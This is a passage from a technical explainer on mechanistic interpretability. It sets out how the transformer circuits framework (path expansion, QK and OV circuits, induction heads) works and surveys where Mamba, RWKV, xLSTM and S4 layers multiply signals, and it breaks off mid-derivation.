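# Can the circuits framework for transformers be extended to gated recurrent models?

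## What does the path expansion of a transformer do, and what does it depend on?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained neural network computes by studying its parameters. Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture of most large language models, in which every position in a text can draw directly on all earlier positions. The main alternative is the recurrent model, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size forward. Recent recurrent models such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM also multiply some of their internal signals by gates, which are other signals computed from the input. A simple transformer can be rewritten exactly as a sum of readable pieces. Whether a gated recurrent model can be rewritten in a similar way depends on which features of the transformer the rewriting uses.

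In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic worked out the method on transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. (GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers and alternates attention with a second kind of layer.) Their main tool is path expansion. They write the transformer as a product of layers and multiply it out into a sum, in which each term is one route from the input tokens to the output predictions. They regard most of the algebra as already known, and their contribution was to use it to interpret trained models.

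### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, here of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector. At the output, an unembedding matrix W_U turns a vector into logits, one score for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then exponentiates and normalises these scores into probabilities for the next token.

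Between the two matrices, each position t has a running vector x_t, the residual stream. Every layer reads x_t through a linear map and adds its output back. Because layers change the stream only by addition, x_t at any depth equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Multiplying the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one therefore gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

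Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, typically 12 heads of 64 dimensions in these small models. Textbooks usually describe the layer as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the same computation into a sum of independent heads. Surveys such as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) now present it this way.

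A single head, writing at token t, does three things. It multiplies the residual stream at each token s up to t by a matrix W_V, adds up the results with weights α_{t,s}, and multiplies the total by a matrix W_O. All three steps are linear, so they collapse into one line:

h(x)_t = Σ_{s≤t} α_{t,s} W_O W_V x_s

Elhage and colleagues write this as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x, where A is the attention pattern, the whole table of mixing weights α_{t,s}. The symbol ⊗ means that A mixes vectors across positions, using the same weights for every dimension, while W_O W_V, or W_OV for short, transforms the vector at each position in the same way.

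The mixing weights also come from the residual stream. The head computes a score x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s for each pair of tokens t and s, and a softmax over s turns the scores for token t into weights that sum to one. W_Q and W_K appear only in the product W_Qᵀ W_K, so they too merge into one matrix, W_QK.

### One layer

With no layers at all, a transformer computes W_U W_E. It can only predict the next token from the present one, so the best this matrix can do is approximate bigram statistics, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding one attention layer gives a product of three factors:

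(Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

The Id in the middle factor is the residual stream passing the layer by. Multiplied out, the product becomes

Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The first term is the direct path, the same bigram matrix as before. Each head adds one term, made of an attention pattern and a matrix. The matrix, W_U W_OV^h W_E, is the head's OV circuit. It has one row and one column for every vocabulary entry, and it gives the change in every logit when the head reads from a given token. The pattern depends on the QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, a matrix of the same size whose entries are the scores between every pair of tokens. Neither matrix depends on the text, so anyone with the weights can compute both without running the model.

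Together, the QK and OV matrices describe rules about three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", the source token is "keep", the present token is "in", and the predicted token is "mind". The QK circuit has a high score for "in" attending to "keep", and the OV circuit has a high entry for "keep" raising the probability of "mind". If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", then "at" must score highly with "keep", and "keep" must raise the probability of "bay". Because the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on the present token, the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". These errors arise because the head represents a function of three tokens as a product, f₁(source, present) · f₂(source, predicted). Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in trained heads, which is decent evidence that the factored form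 describes something real about the models.

Most heads turned out to copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. The eigenvalues of the OV circuit give a summary measure of copying, since a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own probability. By that measure, 10 of 12 heads in one model were copying heads, though a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its own spectral analysis on the same token-to-token matrices, for small models that learn which of two people in a sentence received something.

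The expansion is exact, but interpreting it as a set of three-token rules is only approximate because of the softmax. Attention weights sum to one, so the weight on each source token depends on the scores of the others. Suppose the right continuation is "yes" after "red … up" or "blue … down", and "no" after the other two combinations. No single earlier word helps, and no sum of skip-trigrams can solve the task, but two heads can. One head gives "blue" an enormous score and writes nothing when it reads from that token. When "blue" is absent, the head attends to "up" or "down" and writes "yes" or "no" respectively. The other head does the same with "red" in place of "blue" and the two answers swapped. The OV entries keep their meaning, but a single attention score means little unless one knows what else is in the text.

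### Holding the attention pattern fixed

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model on a text, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the α_{t,s} are constants, no softmax remains inside the network, and the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

That linear function applies to only one text, because the attention patterns change from text to text, although the matrices they multiply stay the same. A head's behaviour thus splits into a fixed matrix and a table of numbers, its attention pattern. The QK circuit explains where those numbers come from.

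Fixing the attention patterns is still standard practice. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a model influence one another on one prompt. Features are directions in the model's activations that seem to stand for something recognisable. The paper also acknowledges a limitation of fixing the patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With the patterns fixed, the graph for this prompt had a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". That link is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the model read from that word rather than another, which is most of what one would want to know.

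### Two layers and the induction head

In a two-layer model, the second layer reads a stream that the first has already written to, so one layer's output can change what information a later layer moves or where that information comes from. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and they distinguish three kinds by which matrix the later head uses to read the earlier head's output.

V-composition goes through W_V, and it shows up directly when one multiplies out the logits. Besides the direct path and one term for each head in either layer, the sum now has a term for every pair of heads h₁ and h₂:

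(A^{h₂} A^{h₁}) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^{h₂} W_OV^{h₁} W_E)

This has the same form as an ordinary head, with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, so it is called a "virtual attention head". For example, two heads that each read from the previous token combine into a virtual head that reads from two tokens back.

Q- and K-composition go through W_Q and W_K. They change the pattern, so no term in the logits represents them. To see them one has to expand the second layer's scores. The score x_tᵀ W_QK x_s has a residual stream on both sides, and each is now an embedding plus first-layer outputs. Multiplying out gives a term with only embeddings, terms with a first-layer head on the query side (token t), terms with one on the key side (token s), and terms with both. A key-side term looks like this, where e_t is the vector that picks out token t in the vocabulary:

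Σ_r α^{h₁}_{s,r} · e_tᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^{h₂} W_OV^{h₁} W_E) e_r

Suppose h₁ is a previous-token head, so its attention weight is close to one at r = s−1 and close to zero elsewhere. The sum then reduces to a comparison between token t and the token just before s. Suppose also that the matrix in brackets has large entries where the two tokens are the same. Then h₂ attends to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. If its OV circuit copies, h₂ is an induction head, and the model predicts that the same token will follow again. In the prompt above, the previous-token head would record at "Sally" that "Aunt" came before it. The second "Aunt" would match that record, and the induction head would copy "Sally".

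Elhage and colleagues tested the account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which word usually follows which are useless on such text, but the heads still attended to the right positions. For every induction head, the eigenvalues of both the OV matrix and the key-side matrix were also strongly positive, which fits the account.

However, their first diagram of the whole model was too simple. They had measured composition by the size of the product of two heads' matrices relative to the sizes of the separate matrices, and found only K-composition with a single first-layer head. They later found that a bug in their software had caused an error in that one diagram. The corrected version shows more composition, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that reads from the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head did not change.

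Induction heads can also be built with Q-composition instead of K-composition. In the version that the walkthrough *induction heads illustrated* describes, the first head moves information about positions and the second uses it to find the token after the match. This version seems to form less easily, and there is no straightforward way to build it in a model that keeps position information out of the residual stream.

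### Measuring how much the paths matter

Two layers of 12 heads form 144 virtual heads, one for each pair of heads across the layers, and deeper models add chains of three or more. Each virtual head could have a negligible effect even if their combined effect were not negligible. They are hard to remove because no activation in the running model corresponds to a single path, and computing every term separately would be impractically slow.

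Elhage and colleagues found a way round this that takes a few runs of the ordinary model:

1. Run the model and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Every head now sees bare embeddings, and the resulting loss (the model's prediction error) is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it once more with the same patterns, and add to the stream the outputs saved in the previous run. The loss now includes paths through one head. Save the new outputs, which already contain the effect of one head on another.
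4. Repeat. Each further run admits paths that are one head longer.

The difference between successive losses measures the contribution of paths of a given length. In the two-layer model, paths through two heads reduced the loss very little, and among individual heads, those in the second layer mattered most. Because the attention patterns are held at their true values throughout, the procedure tests only V-composition. The induction heads depend on the first layer through their attention patterns, so the procedure cannot detect that dependence.

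### Where the expansion stops

Ordinary transformers also contain MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which multiply the residual stream by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. Path expansion works before and after the nonlinear function, but not across it. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that one can understand less than a third of the model without understanding its MLP layers. One proposed remedy is bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of their input and have no other nonlinearity.

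In practice, researchers often leave the MLPs whole and expand around them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a small model with two attention blocks and two MLPs, and gets a graph with 15 edges before splitting up the attention blocks. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that an MLP layer with ℓ neurons equals a sum of ℓ attention heads of dimension one, given an extra bias token and an unusual rule for which tokens a head can attend to. This formally removes the obstacle, but it moves the nonlinearity into the attention patterns, so fixing the patterns now means fixing the response of every neuron.

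Layer normalisation is a smaller problem for the expansion. Before each layer reads from the stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the whole vector by one number that depends on the input. That number can be factored out of every later matrix multiplication, so it only rescales the paths that pass through that point. According to Elhage and colleagues, this makes the sizes of paths through different layers harder to compare.

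The expanded matrices are also very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* compares understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but nobody could hold all of it in their head. The expansion was large even in the favourable case that Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation, replaced its MLP with an approximation built from more interpretable units, and multiplied everything out. The 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million weights. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, but tens of millions of useful weights remained. Large weights were also an unreliable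 guide to the model's behaviour. The largest direct-path weight from the token "IN" raised "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. An exact expansion can therefore contain many large weights that are by-products of squeezing many connections through a narrow residual stream, so a circuit read from the weights needs to be checked against data.

### What the method needs

The expansion of an attention-only transformer rests on four properties, and another architecture may have some of them without the others.

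The path expansion requires each layer to add its output to a common stream. Each factor in the product is then the identity plus the layer's own term, so the product expands into a sum over paths. Without this addition, there would be only one path, which would pass through every layer.

Each layer must also be linear once its pattern is fixed. This requirement is weak on its own, because almost any network becomes linear on a given input if enough numbers are fixed, as the rewriting of MLPs into attention heads shows. It is useful in the attention-only case because the fixed numbers are few and a separate circuit explains them.

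All the dimensions that a head moves must share one pattern. This is easy to overlook, and it is what allows a head to have an OV matrix at all. If each of a head's 64 dimensions had its own pattern A^{(i)}, the head would become

Σ_i A^{(i)} ⊗ o_i v_iᵀ

where o_i is the i-th column of W_O and v_iᵀ the i-th row of W_V. The expansion would still be exact. But each head would now supply 64 terms, each with a matrix of rank one, and the combined effect of reading from a token would differ from one pair of positions to the next. In the two-layer model the 144 virtual heads would become 589,824.

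Some position embeddings are milder departures. Rotary position embeddings, a common scheme, make attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, but *RoVE* (2026) points out that the OV matrix remains a single fixed matrix. *RoVE* proposes a variant that also rotates the moved vectors, so it needs a separate end-to-end matrix for each distance.

The shared pattern limits the transformer too. According to *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026), a transformer can only switch whole heads on or off as writers and readers. If heads use overlapping parts of the stream, connecting writer 1 to reader 1 and writer 3 to reader 3 also connects writer 1 to reader 3 and writer 3 to reader 1. This is much the same defect as "keep … at mind", but it occurs between heads rather than within one.

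Finally, the attention scores behind the pattern must be a bilinear function of the tokens, or of whatever the stream contains, meaning linear in the query side and linear in the key side. Without this property, a score would not split into pairwise terms when the stream is a sum, and the induction head could not be derived algebraically. Kamath and colleagues rely on this property in a production model. They write the stream at each position as a sum of features and list every product of a query-side feature with a key-side feature. For "Aunt Sally", the important heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed those features on the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names.

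This expansion does not include the softmax. A position can receive high attention because its own score is high or because the scores of other positions are low. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for all positions, including the negative terms, but they had to identify the important inhibitory effects by hand.

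## Where do Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM multiply one signal by another?

Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM all keep the transformer's residual stream, but their layers multiply signals in more places than attention does. How much a multiplication complicates path expansion depends on its factors. If both are linear functions of the stream, the product splits into one term for each pair of paths, but a factor that has passed through a sigmoid or an exponential doesn't split. To tell what can be expanded, we therefore need to list the multiplications and the functions that feed them.

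### A recurrent layer and its state

A recurrent layer has a fixed-size memory called its state, h_t. At each token, the layer computes a new state from the old state and the current input u_t, then computes an output y_t from the new state.

The simplest version that matters here is

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B u_t

y_t = C h_t

where A, B and C are learned constants. This is a time-invariant layer, and it multiplies signals only by constants. S4, a forerunner of Mamba, has layers of this kind.

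*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) shows a limitation of layers whose parameters don't depend on the input, using a task called Selective Copying. The model must memorise certain tokens and ignore filler tokens scattered randomly among them. An S4 layer on its own reached 18.3% accuracy. The same layer reached 56.4% inside the Mamba block, which multiplies the layer's output by a gate. When Gu and Dao instead made the layer's parameters depend on the input, accuracy rose to 97.0% without an output gate and 99.8% inside the Mamba block. Their explanation is that an output gate acts on one token at a time and cannot change how information passes between tokens.

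The gates inside the recurrence therefore serve a different purpose from the gate after it. Inside the recurrence, an input-dependent factor can multiply the old state, what the layer writes into the state, or what it reads out. A layer is selective if it has at least one such factor.

### Mamba

A Mamba layer starts from the residual stream x_t, after normalisation, and proceeds as follows. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication element by element.

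1. Two matrices multiply x_t and give two vectors, each twice as wide as the stream. One goes towards the recurrence and the other becomes the output gate.
2. A short convolution replaces each channel of the first vector with a weighted sum of its values at the current token and a few tokens before it. The weights are learned constants, so this step is linear.
3. The SiLU function, SiLU(v) = v · σ(v), acts on each channel. Here σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^{−v}) is the sigmoid, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is u_t.
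4. The layer computes three further quantities from u_t. The write vector B_t = W_B u_t and the read vector C_t = W_C u_t have N entries each, and all channels share them. The step size Δ_t = softplus(W_Δ u_t + b) has one entry per channel. The function softplus(v) = log(1 + e^v) keeps it positive.
5. Each channel i has its own state of N numbers and runs the recurrence

   h_t^{(i)} = exp(Δ_t^{(i)} A^{(i)}) ⊙ h_{t−1}^{(i)} + Δ_t^{(i)} B_t u_t^{(i)}

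   y_t^{(i)} = C_tᵀ h_t^{(i)}

6. The layer multiplies y_t by the output gate z_t = SiLU(W_z x_t), applies an output matrix, and adds the result W_out(y_t ⊙ z_t) to the stream.

The entries of A^{(i)} are negative learned constants, so the decay exp(Δ_t A) lies between 0 and 1. A large step size Δ_t nearly erases the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a small one keeps the old state and adds little of the new token. Gu and Dao left A independent of the input because it acts only through the product Δ_t A, which already varies with the input.

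Mamba multiplies several signals together even within a single token. Token t's own contribution to y_t^{(i)} is Δ_t^{(i)} (C_tᵀ B_t) u_t^{(i)}, a product of three linear functions of u_t and one softplus, which the output gate then multiplies once more. Because u_t has already passed through SiLU, none of these factors is linear in the residual stream.

Mamba's released code also differs from its published formula. Mamba is derived from continuous-time equations, in which Δ_t is how long a token lasts. Converting those equations exactly, with the input held constant over each step, gives the write term a factor of (exp(Δ_t A) − 1)/A, which is the formula in the Mamba paper. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the released implementations of Mamba and Mamba-2 use Δ_t instead. The developers' blog post *Mamba-3 Part 2* notes that the two factors are approximately equal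 when Δ_t A is small, because exp(Δ_t A) is then close to 1 + Δ_t A.

The difference affects how one should read the step size. Gu and Dao prove that with one state entry per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, the published formula reduces to a classical gate:

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t u_t, with g_t = σ(v_t)

where v_t is a linear function of the input. The weights on old and new always sum to one. With the formula in the code, the decay is the same but the new token gets the weight log(1 + e^{v_t}). At v_t = 3 the old state keeps about 5% of its size either way, but the new token's weight is 0.95 by the paper's formula and 3.05 by the code's. Anyone who analyses a released Mamba model needs the second version.

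### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified the recurrence so that it would run faster on graphics processors. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels each. All channels in a head share one step size and one decay, so the N separate decays per channel shrink to a single number a_t. If the states of a head's channels stand side by side as the columns of a matrix H_t, the recurrence becomes

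H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t u_tᵀ, with a_t = exp(Δ_t A)

y_t = H_tᵀ C_t

This is a large change for circuits, though it seems minor for speed, because an attention head has a single OV matrix only because all its dimensions share one attention pattern.

Mamba-2 also computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t directly from the residual stream instead of from u_t. Dao and Gu made this change to halve the communication between processors that share a layer. By default, B_t and C_t then pass through SiLU. After the output gate, a GroupNorm step rescales each group of channels according to how widely its values spread, much as layer normalisation does in a transformer.

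Mamba-3 makes the recurrence itself richer. Its first change is a third term:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + β_t B_{t−1} u_{t−1} + γ_t B_t u_t

with β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t a_t and γ_t = λ_t Δ_t. The number λ_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input. At λ_t = 1 the middle term vanishes and the update is Mamba-2's. Otherwise the layer writes each token in two instalments, one when the token arrives and one a step later. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as a convolution of width two inside the recurrence. Unlike the short convolution in Mamba, its weights vary with the input, so it adds multiplications where the older one added none. Mamba-3 also computes A from the input, although Lahoti and colleagues found that a constant A performed about as well.

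The second change is a rotation. Mamba-2 can only shrink its old state, because a_t lies between 0 and 1. Mamba-3 also rotates the state, two entries at a time, by angles computed from the input:

h_t = a_t R_t h_{t−1} + (write terms)

where R_t is a matrix of 2×2 rotation blocks. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate the benefit with parity, the task of following whether the number of ones so far is odd. A half-turn at every one and no turn at every zero solves it. On sequences longer than those in training, Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity, on a scale where guessing scores about zero. Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, and Mamba-3 without the rotations 2.3%.

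The Mamba-3 layer rotates B_t and C_t by the sum of all angles since the start of the text, which gives the same output as rotating the state explicitly. This is the rotary embedding of transformers, except that the sines and cosines depend on all the layer's inputs so far, while a transformer's angles follow a fixed schedule.

An optional third change lets a head write several products into its state for each token. B_t and u_t then have R columns each instead of one, so the write term has rank up to R. Lahoti and colleagues use R = 4. The added products are of the same kind as those in Mamba-2.

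Mamba-3 drops the short convolution. Lahoti and colleagues normalise B_t and C_t and add learned constants to them, which they suspect act somewhat like a convolution. In their tests at 440 million parameters, the full model reached a perplexity of 15.72 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Removing the constants raised it to 16.49, and removing the three-term recurrence as well raised it to 16.68. Adding the short convolution back to the full model gave 15.85, so it no longer helped. Mamba-3 also drops the SiLU that followed the convolution, which makes u_t a linear function of the normalised stream. In this one respect, Mamba-3 is closer than its predecessors to an attention head, because the vectors an attention head moves are also linear in the stream.

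### RWKV

RWKV is an open-source family of recurrent language models that grew out of attempts to make attention more efficient. In its layers, the key k_t and the receptance r_t correspond roughly to Mamba's write and read vectors, and the value v_t to the input u_t.

The fourth version, which Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, introduced, computes each of these vectors from a blend of the current and the previous token:

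k_t = W_k (μ_k ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ_k) ⊙ x_{t−1})

and likewise for r_t and v_t, each with its own learned μ. This is the token shift. It is linear and does the work of a convolution of width two.

The recurrence then keeps two running sums for every channel, a numerator p_t and a denominator q_t:

p_t = e^{−w} ⊙ p_{t−1} + e^{k_t} ⊙ v_t

q_t = e^{−w} ⊙ q_{t−1} + e^{k_t}

The output y_t is p_t divided by q_t, with a learned bonus for the current token, and the gate σ(r_t) multiplies the result. The decay e^{−w} is a learned constant that differs between channels but is the same at every token. The factors e^{k_t} and q_t do depend on the input: e^{k_t} multiplies the value as it enters the state, and the normaliser q_t divides when the state is read. As in softmax attention, the weights on all tokens sum to one, but each channel has its own set of weights, and they don't depend on any comparison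 between the current token and an earlier one.

RWKV-5 has such a comparison. In *Eagle and Finch* (2024), Peng, Goldstein and colleagues replaced the two sums with a matrix state for each head:

H_t = diag(w) H_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

The layer reads the state by multiplying it by r_t, so the dot product of r_t with an earlier token's key now scales what that token contributes. Here diag(w) is a diagonal matrix of decays, which are still learned constants. The layer no longer uses the exponential of the key or the normaliser. Instead, a layer normalisation for each head keeps outputs in range, and a SiLU gate follows it.

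In an attention-only transformer, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Peng and colleagues observe that the token shift makes an induction head possible within a single layer, because a token-shifted key can hold the current token and the previous one in separate subspaces. They argue this from the architecture and don't show that trained models use it.

RWKV-6 keeps the matrix state but computes the decay from the input:

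w_t = exp(−exp(d_t))

where d_t is the output of a small network with a tanh inside (a function that squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1). The blend of current and previous token in the token shift now depends on the input as well, through another small tanh network. The token shift therefore becomes a gate in its own right. A decay in RWKV-6 is a double exponential of a tanh network, whose input is a blend that a second tanh network has set. Of all the decays in this family, it is the furthest removed from a linear function of the stream.

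In RWKV-7, the work of Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, the transition is no longer diagonal:

H_t = [diag(w_t) − (η_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_tᵀ] H_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

The vector κ_t is a second key, scaled to length one, and η_t is a vector of sigmoids. The product κ_tᵀ H_{t−1} is the value the state currently holds under the key κ_t. The update subtracts some or all of that value before writing the new one. Decay alone cannot do this, since it shrinks everything in a channel regardless of which key the layer stored it under. The drawback is that the new state in one key channel depends on the old state in all the others. The update also multiplies the old state by more factors than before, because it uses κ_t twice and η_t once.

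RWKV-7 simplifies some of the surrounding parts. The token shift uses a constant blend again, which speeds up training, and the decay passes through a sigmoid that keeps it above about 0.55. The output gate is a small network with sigmoids in the middle.

In every layer after the first, the value v_t is a gated blend of that layer's own value and the value the first layer computed for the same token. Information from the first layer therefore reaches every later layer without passing through the residual stream. A path expansion can include these routes as extra terms, but multiplying out the residual stream alone would miss them.

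### xLSTM

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) dates from the 1990s and was the standard architecture for generating text before transformers. Three gates control what enters its memory cell, what stays and what leaves. *xLSTM* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2024) introduced two updated versions, one with a matrix memory (mLSTM) and one with a memory of single numbers (sLSTM).

The mLSTM update closely resembles those of Mamba-2 and RWKV-5:

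H_t = f_t H_{t−1} + i_t k_t v_tᵀ

n_t = f_t n_{t−1} + i_t k_t

y_t = H_tᵀ q_t / max(|n_tᵀ q_t|, 1)

The vectors q_t, k_t and v_t are the query, key and value, named as in attention. The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t are single numbers for each head. In the usual form, f_t is the sigmoid of a linear function of the input, and i_t is the exponential of a different linear function of the input. The layer then normalises y_t and multiplies it by an output gate. Implementations track a running maximum to stop the exponentials from overflowing, but this maximum cancels out of the result.

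Unlike a sigmoid, the exponential input gate has no upper limit. A token whose gate argument is 5 higher than another's enters the state with about 148 times the weight. Together with the normaliser n_t, this allows a late token to override what the state already holds, which Beck and colleagues found the original LSTM struggled to do. Unlike softmax weights, the normalised token weights can be negative, and they sum to one only when n_tᵀ q_t is at least 1.

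The original mLSTM block computes queries and keys after a convolution of width four, while the values bypass it. In scaling the architecture to 7 billion parameters, *xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel et al., 2025) dropped the convolution and computed all three with plain matrices. It also passed the arguments of the two gates through 15 · tanh(v/15), which keeps them between −15 and 15 and made training more stable. The final logits pass through a similar function with a limit of 30, so even the model's last step is not quite linear.

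The sLSTM differs from every other recurrence here. Its state is a vector of cells c_t with a normaliser n_t:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ v_t

n_t = f_t ⊙ n_{t−1} + i_t

y_t = o_t ⊙ c_t / n_t

This looks harmless, but the gates and the value all depend on the previous output as well as on the current input. The input gate, for example, is

i_t = exp(W_i x_t + R_i y_{t−1} + b_i)

and f_t, o_t and v_t have matrices R of their own. Since y_{t−1} comes from the old state, the product f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} multiplies the old state by a nonlinear function of itself. Knowing the layer's inputs is then not enough to know its gates. The feedback also forces the layer to process tokens strictly one after another, which slows training. In their 2024 paper, Beck and colleagues used few sLSTM blocks in some of their models (6 out of 48 in one configuration), and xLSTM 7B has none.

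### The architectures side by side

In the table, a normaliser is a running sum that the layer divides its output by. The table leaves out the layer normalisation, or something similar, that most of the models also apply to y_t.

| Model | Decay depends on input | Transition | Output gate | Normaliser | Convolution or token shift | Linear in its state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Yes, N decays per channel | Diagonal | Yes | No | Convolution | Yes |
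| Mamba-2 | Yes, one per head | Diagonal, all entries equal | Yes | No | Convolution | Yes |
| Mamba-3 | Yes, one per head, plus angles | 2×2 rotation blocks | Yes | No | Neither | Yes |
| RWKV-4 | No | Diagonal | Yes | Yes | Token shift | Yes |
| RWKV-5 | No | Diagonal | Yes | No | Token shift | Yes |
| RWKV-6 | Yes, one per key channel | Diagonal | Yes | No | Token shift, input-dependent | Yes |
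| RWKV-7 | Yes, one per key channel | Diagonal plus rank one | Yes | No | Token shift | Yes |
| mLSTM (2024) | Yes, one per head | Diagonal, all entries equal | Yes | Yes | Convolution | Yes |
| mLSTM in xLSTM 7B | Yes, one per head | Diagonal, all entries equal | Yes | Yes | Neither | Yes |
| sLSTM | Yes, and on the previous output | Diagonal, but the gates mix cells | Yes | Yes | Optional convolution | No |

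The last column covers only the state update. In RWKV-4 and mLSTM, the running sums are linear in their old values, but the output is a ratio of two of them. Every recurrence in the table, even those marked "yes", depends nonlinearly on its inputs.

Several of these models also have gates outside the recurrence. Mamba-3 and xLSTM 7B alternate their recurrent layers with SwiGLU layers, a common kind of MLP that multiplies one linear function of its input by the SiLU of another. RWKV-4 to RWKV-6 have a sigmoid gate in the corresponding layers, and RWKV-7 replaces it with a plain two-layer MLP. These gates pose the same problem as the MLPs of an ordinary transformer, since they act on a single token (or on two neighbouring tokens, with token shift).

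### Which released models use these layers

By March 2025, purely recurrent language models in the 7-billion-parameter class included Falcon-Mamba, a Mamba version of Codestral, RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and xLSTM 7B. The RWKV project had also released seven RWKV-7 models with up to 2.9 billion parameters.

The larger models are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention. Lahoti and colleagues report in 2026 that developers have built Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers into large hybrids that match pure transformers at much lower cost, and they cite 2025 work by teams including Kimi, NVIDIA and Tencent Hunyuan. Gated DeltaNet is a close relative of RWKV-7, with the update

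H_t = a_t (I − η_t k_t k_tᵀ) H_{t−1} + η_t k_t v_tᵀ

where a_t and η_t are single numbers and I is the identity matrix. It clears the value stored under a key and writes the new one under the same key, whereas RWKV-7 can use two different keys.

Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones because a recurrent state of fixed size cannot hold everything in a long text. On FDA, a test of extracting information from loosely structured documents, Lahoti and colleagues measured 58.4% for a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters and 23.7% for a pure Mamba-2 model. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-2 layers scored 71.0%. Dao and Gu had earlier found that replacing six Mamba-2 layers with attention in a 48-layer model lowered perplexity from 8.60 to 8.26, compared with 8.68 for their pure transformer baseline. Lahoti and colleagues expect recurrent layers to appear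 mainly in hybrids. At their ratio of five to one, the QK and OV circuits of attention heads would cover only a sixth of the layers that move information between tokens.

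## Which recurrent layers can be expanded exactly from their weights?

Time-invariant recurrent layers, which include S4, its simplified version S4D and the Linear Recurrent Unit, are the easiest to expand. Because their parameters are constant, the same expansion holds for every text, and one can compute it without running the model. But a time-invariant layer cannot select inputs by their content. Several architectures therefore add a few multiplications, some of which still allow an exact expansion.

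### From recurrence to kernel

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced S4, which runs the recurrence h_t = A h_{t−1} + B u_t, y_t = C h_t separately on each channel. Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives

h_0 = B u_0

h_1 = AB u_0 + B u_1

h_2 = A²B u_0 + AB u_1 + B u_2

and so on. Multiplying by C then gives the output as a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

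y_t = Σ_{s≤t} K_{t−s} u_s, with K_d = C A^d B

The mixing weight α_{t,s} is K_{t−s}, so it depends only on the distance between the two tokens. This makes the operation a convolution with kernel K_0, K_1, K_2, …. S4 derives A and B from continuous-time parameters and a step size, which are also constant after training. The mixing pattern is therefore the same for all texts, whereas fixing an attention head's pattern gives a linear function that is valid for only one text.

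Each channel has its own kernel, so the layer lacks the shared pattern that gives an attention head its single OV matrix. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) treats the channels together as one large recurrence with block-diagonal matrices. Sorting that recurrence's terms by distance instead of by channel brings readable matrices back. Let W_in and W_out be the matrices before and after the recurrence (S4 itself has only the one after), and let D_d be the diagonal matrix that holds every channel's weight K_d. A token d positions back then acts on the stream through the matrix M_d = W_out D_d W_in, and a one-layer model expands to

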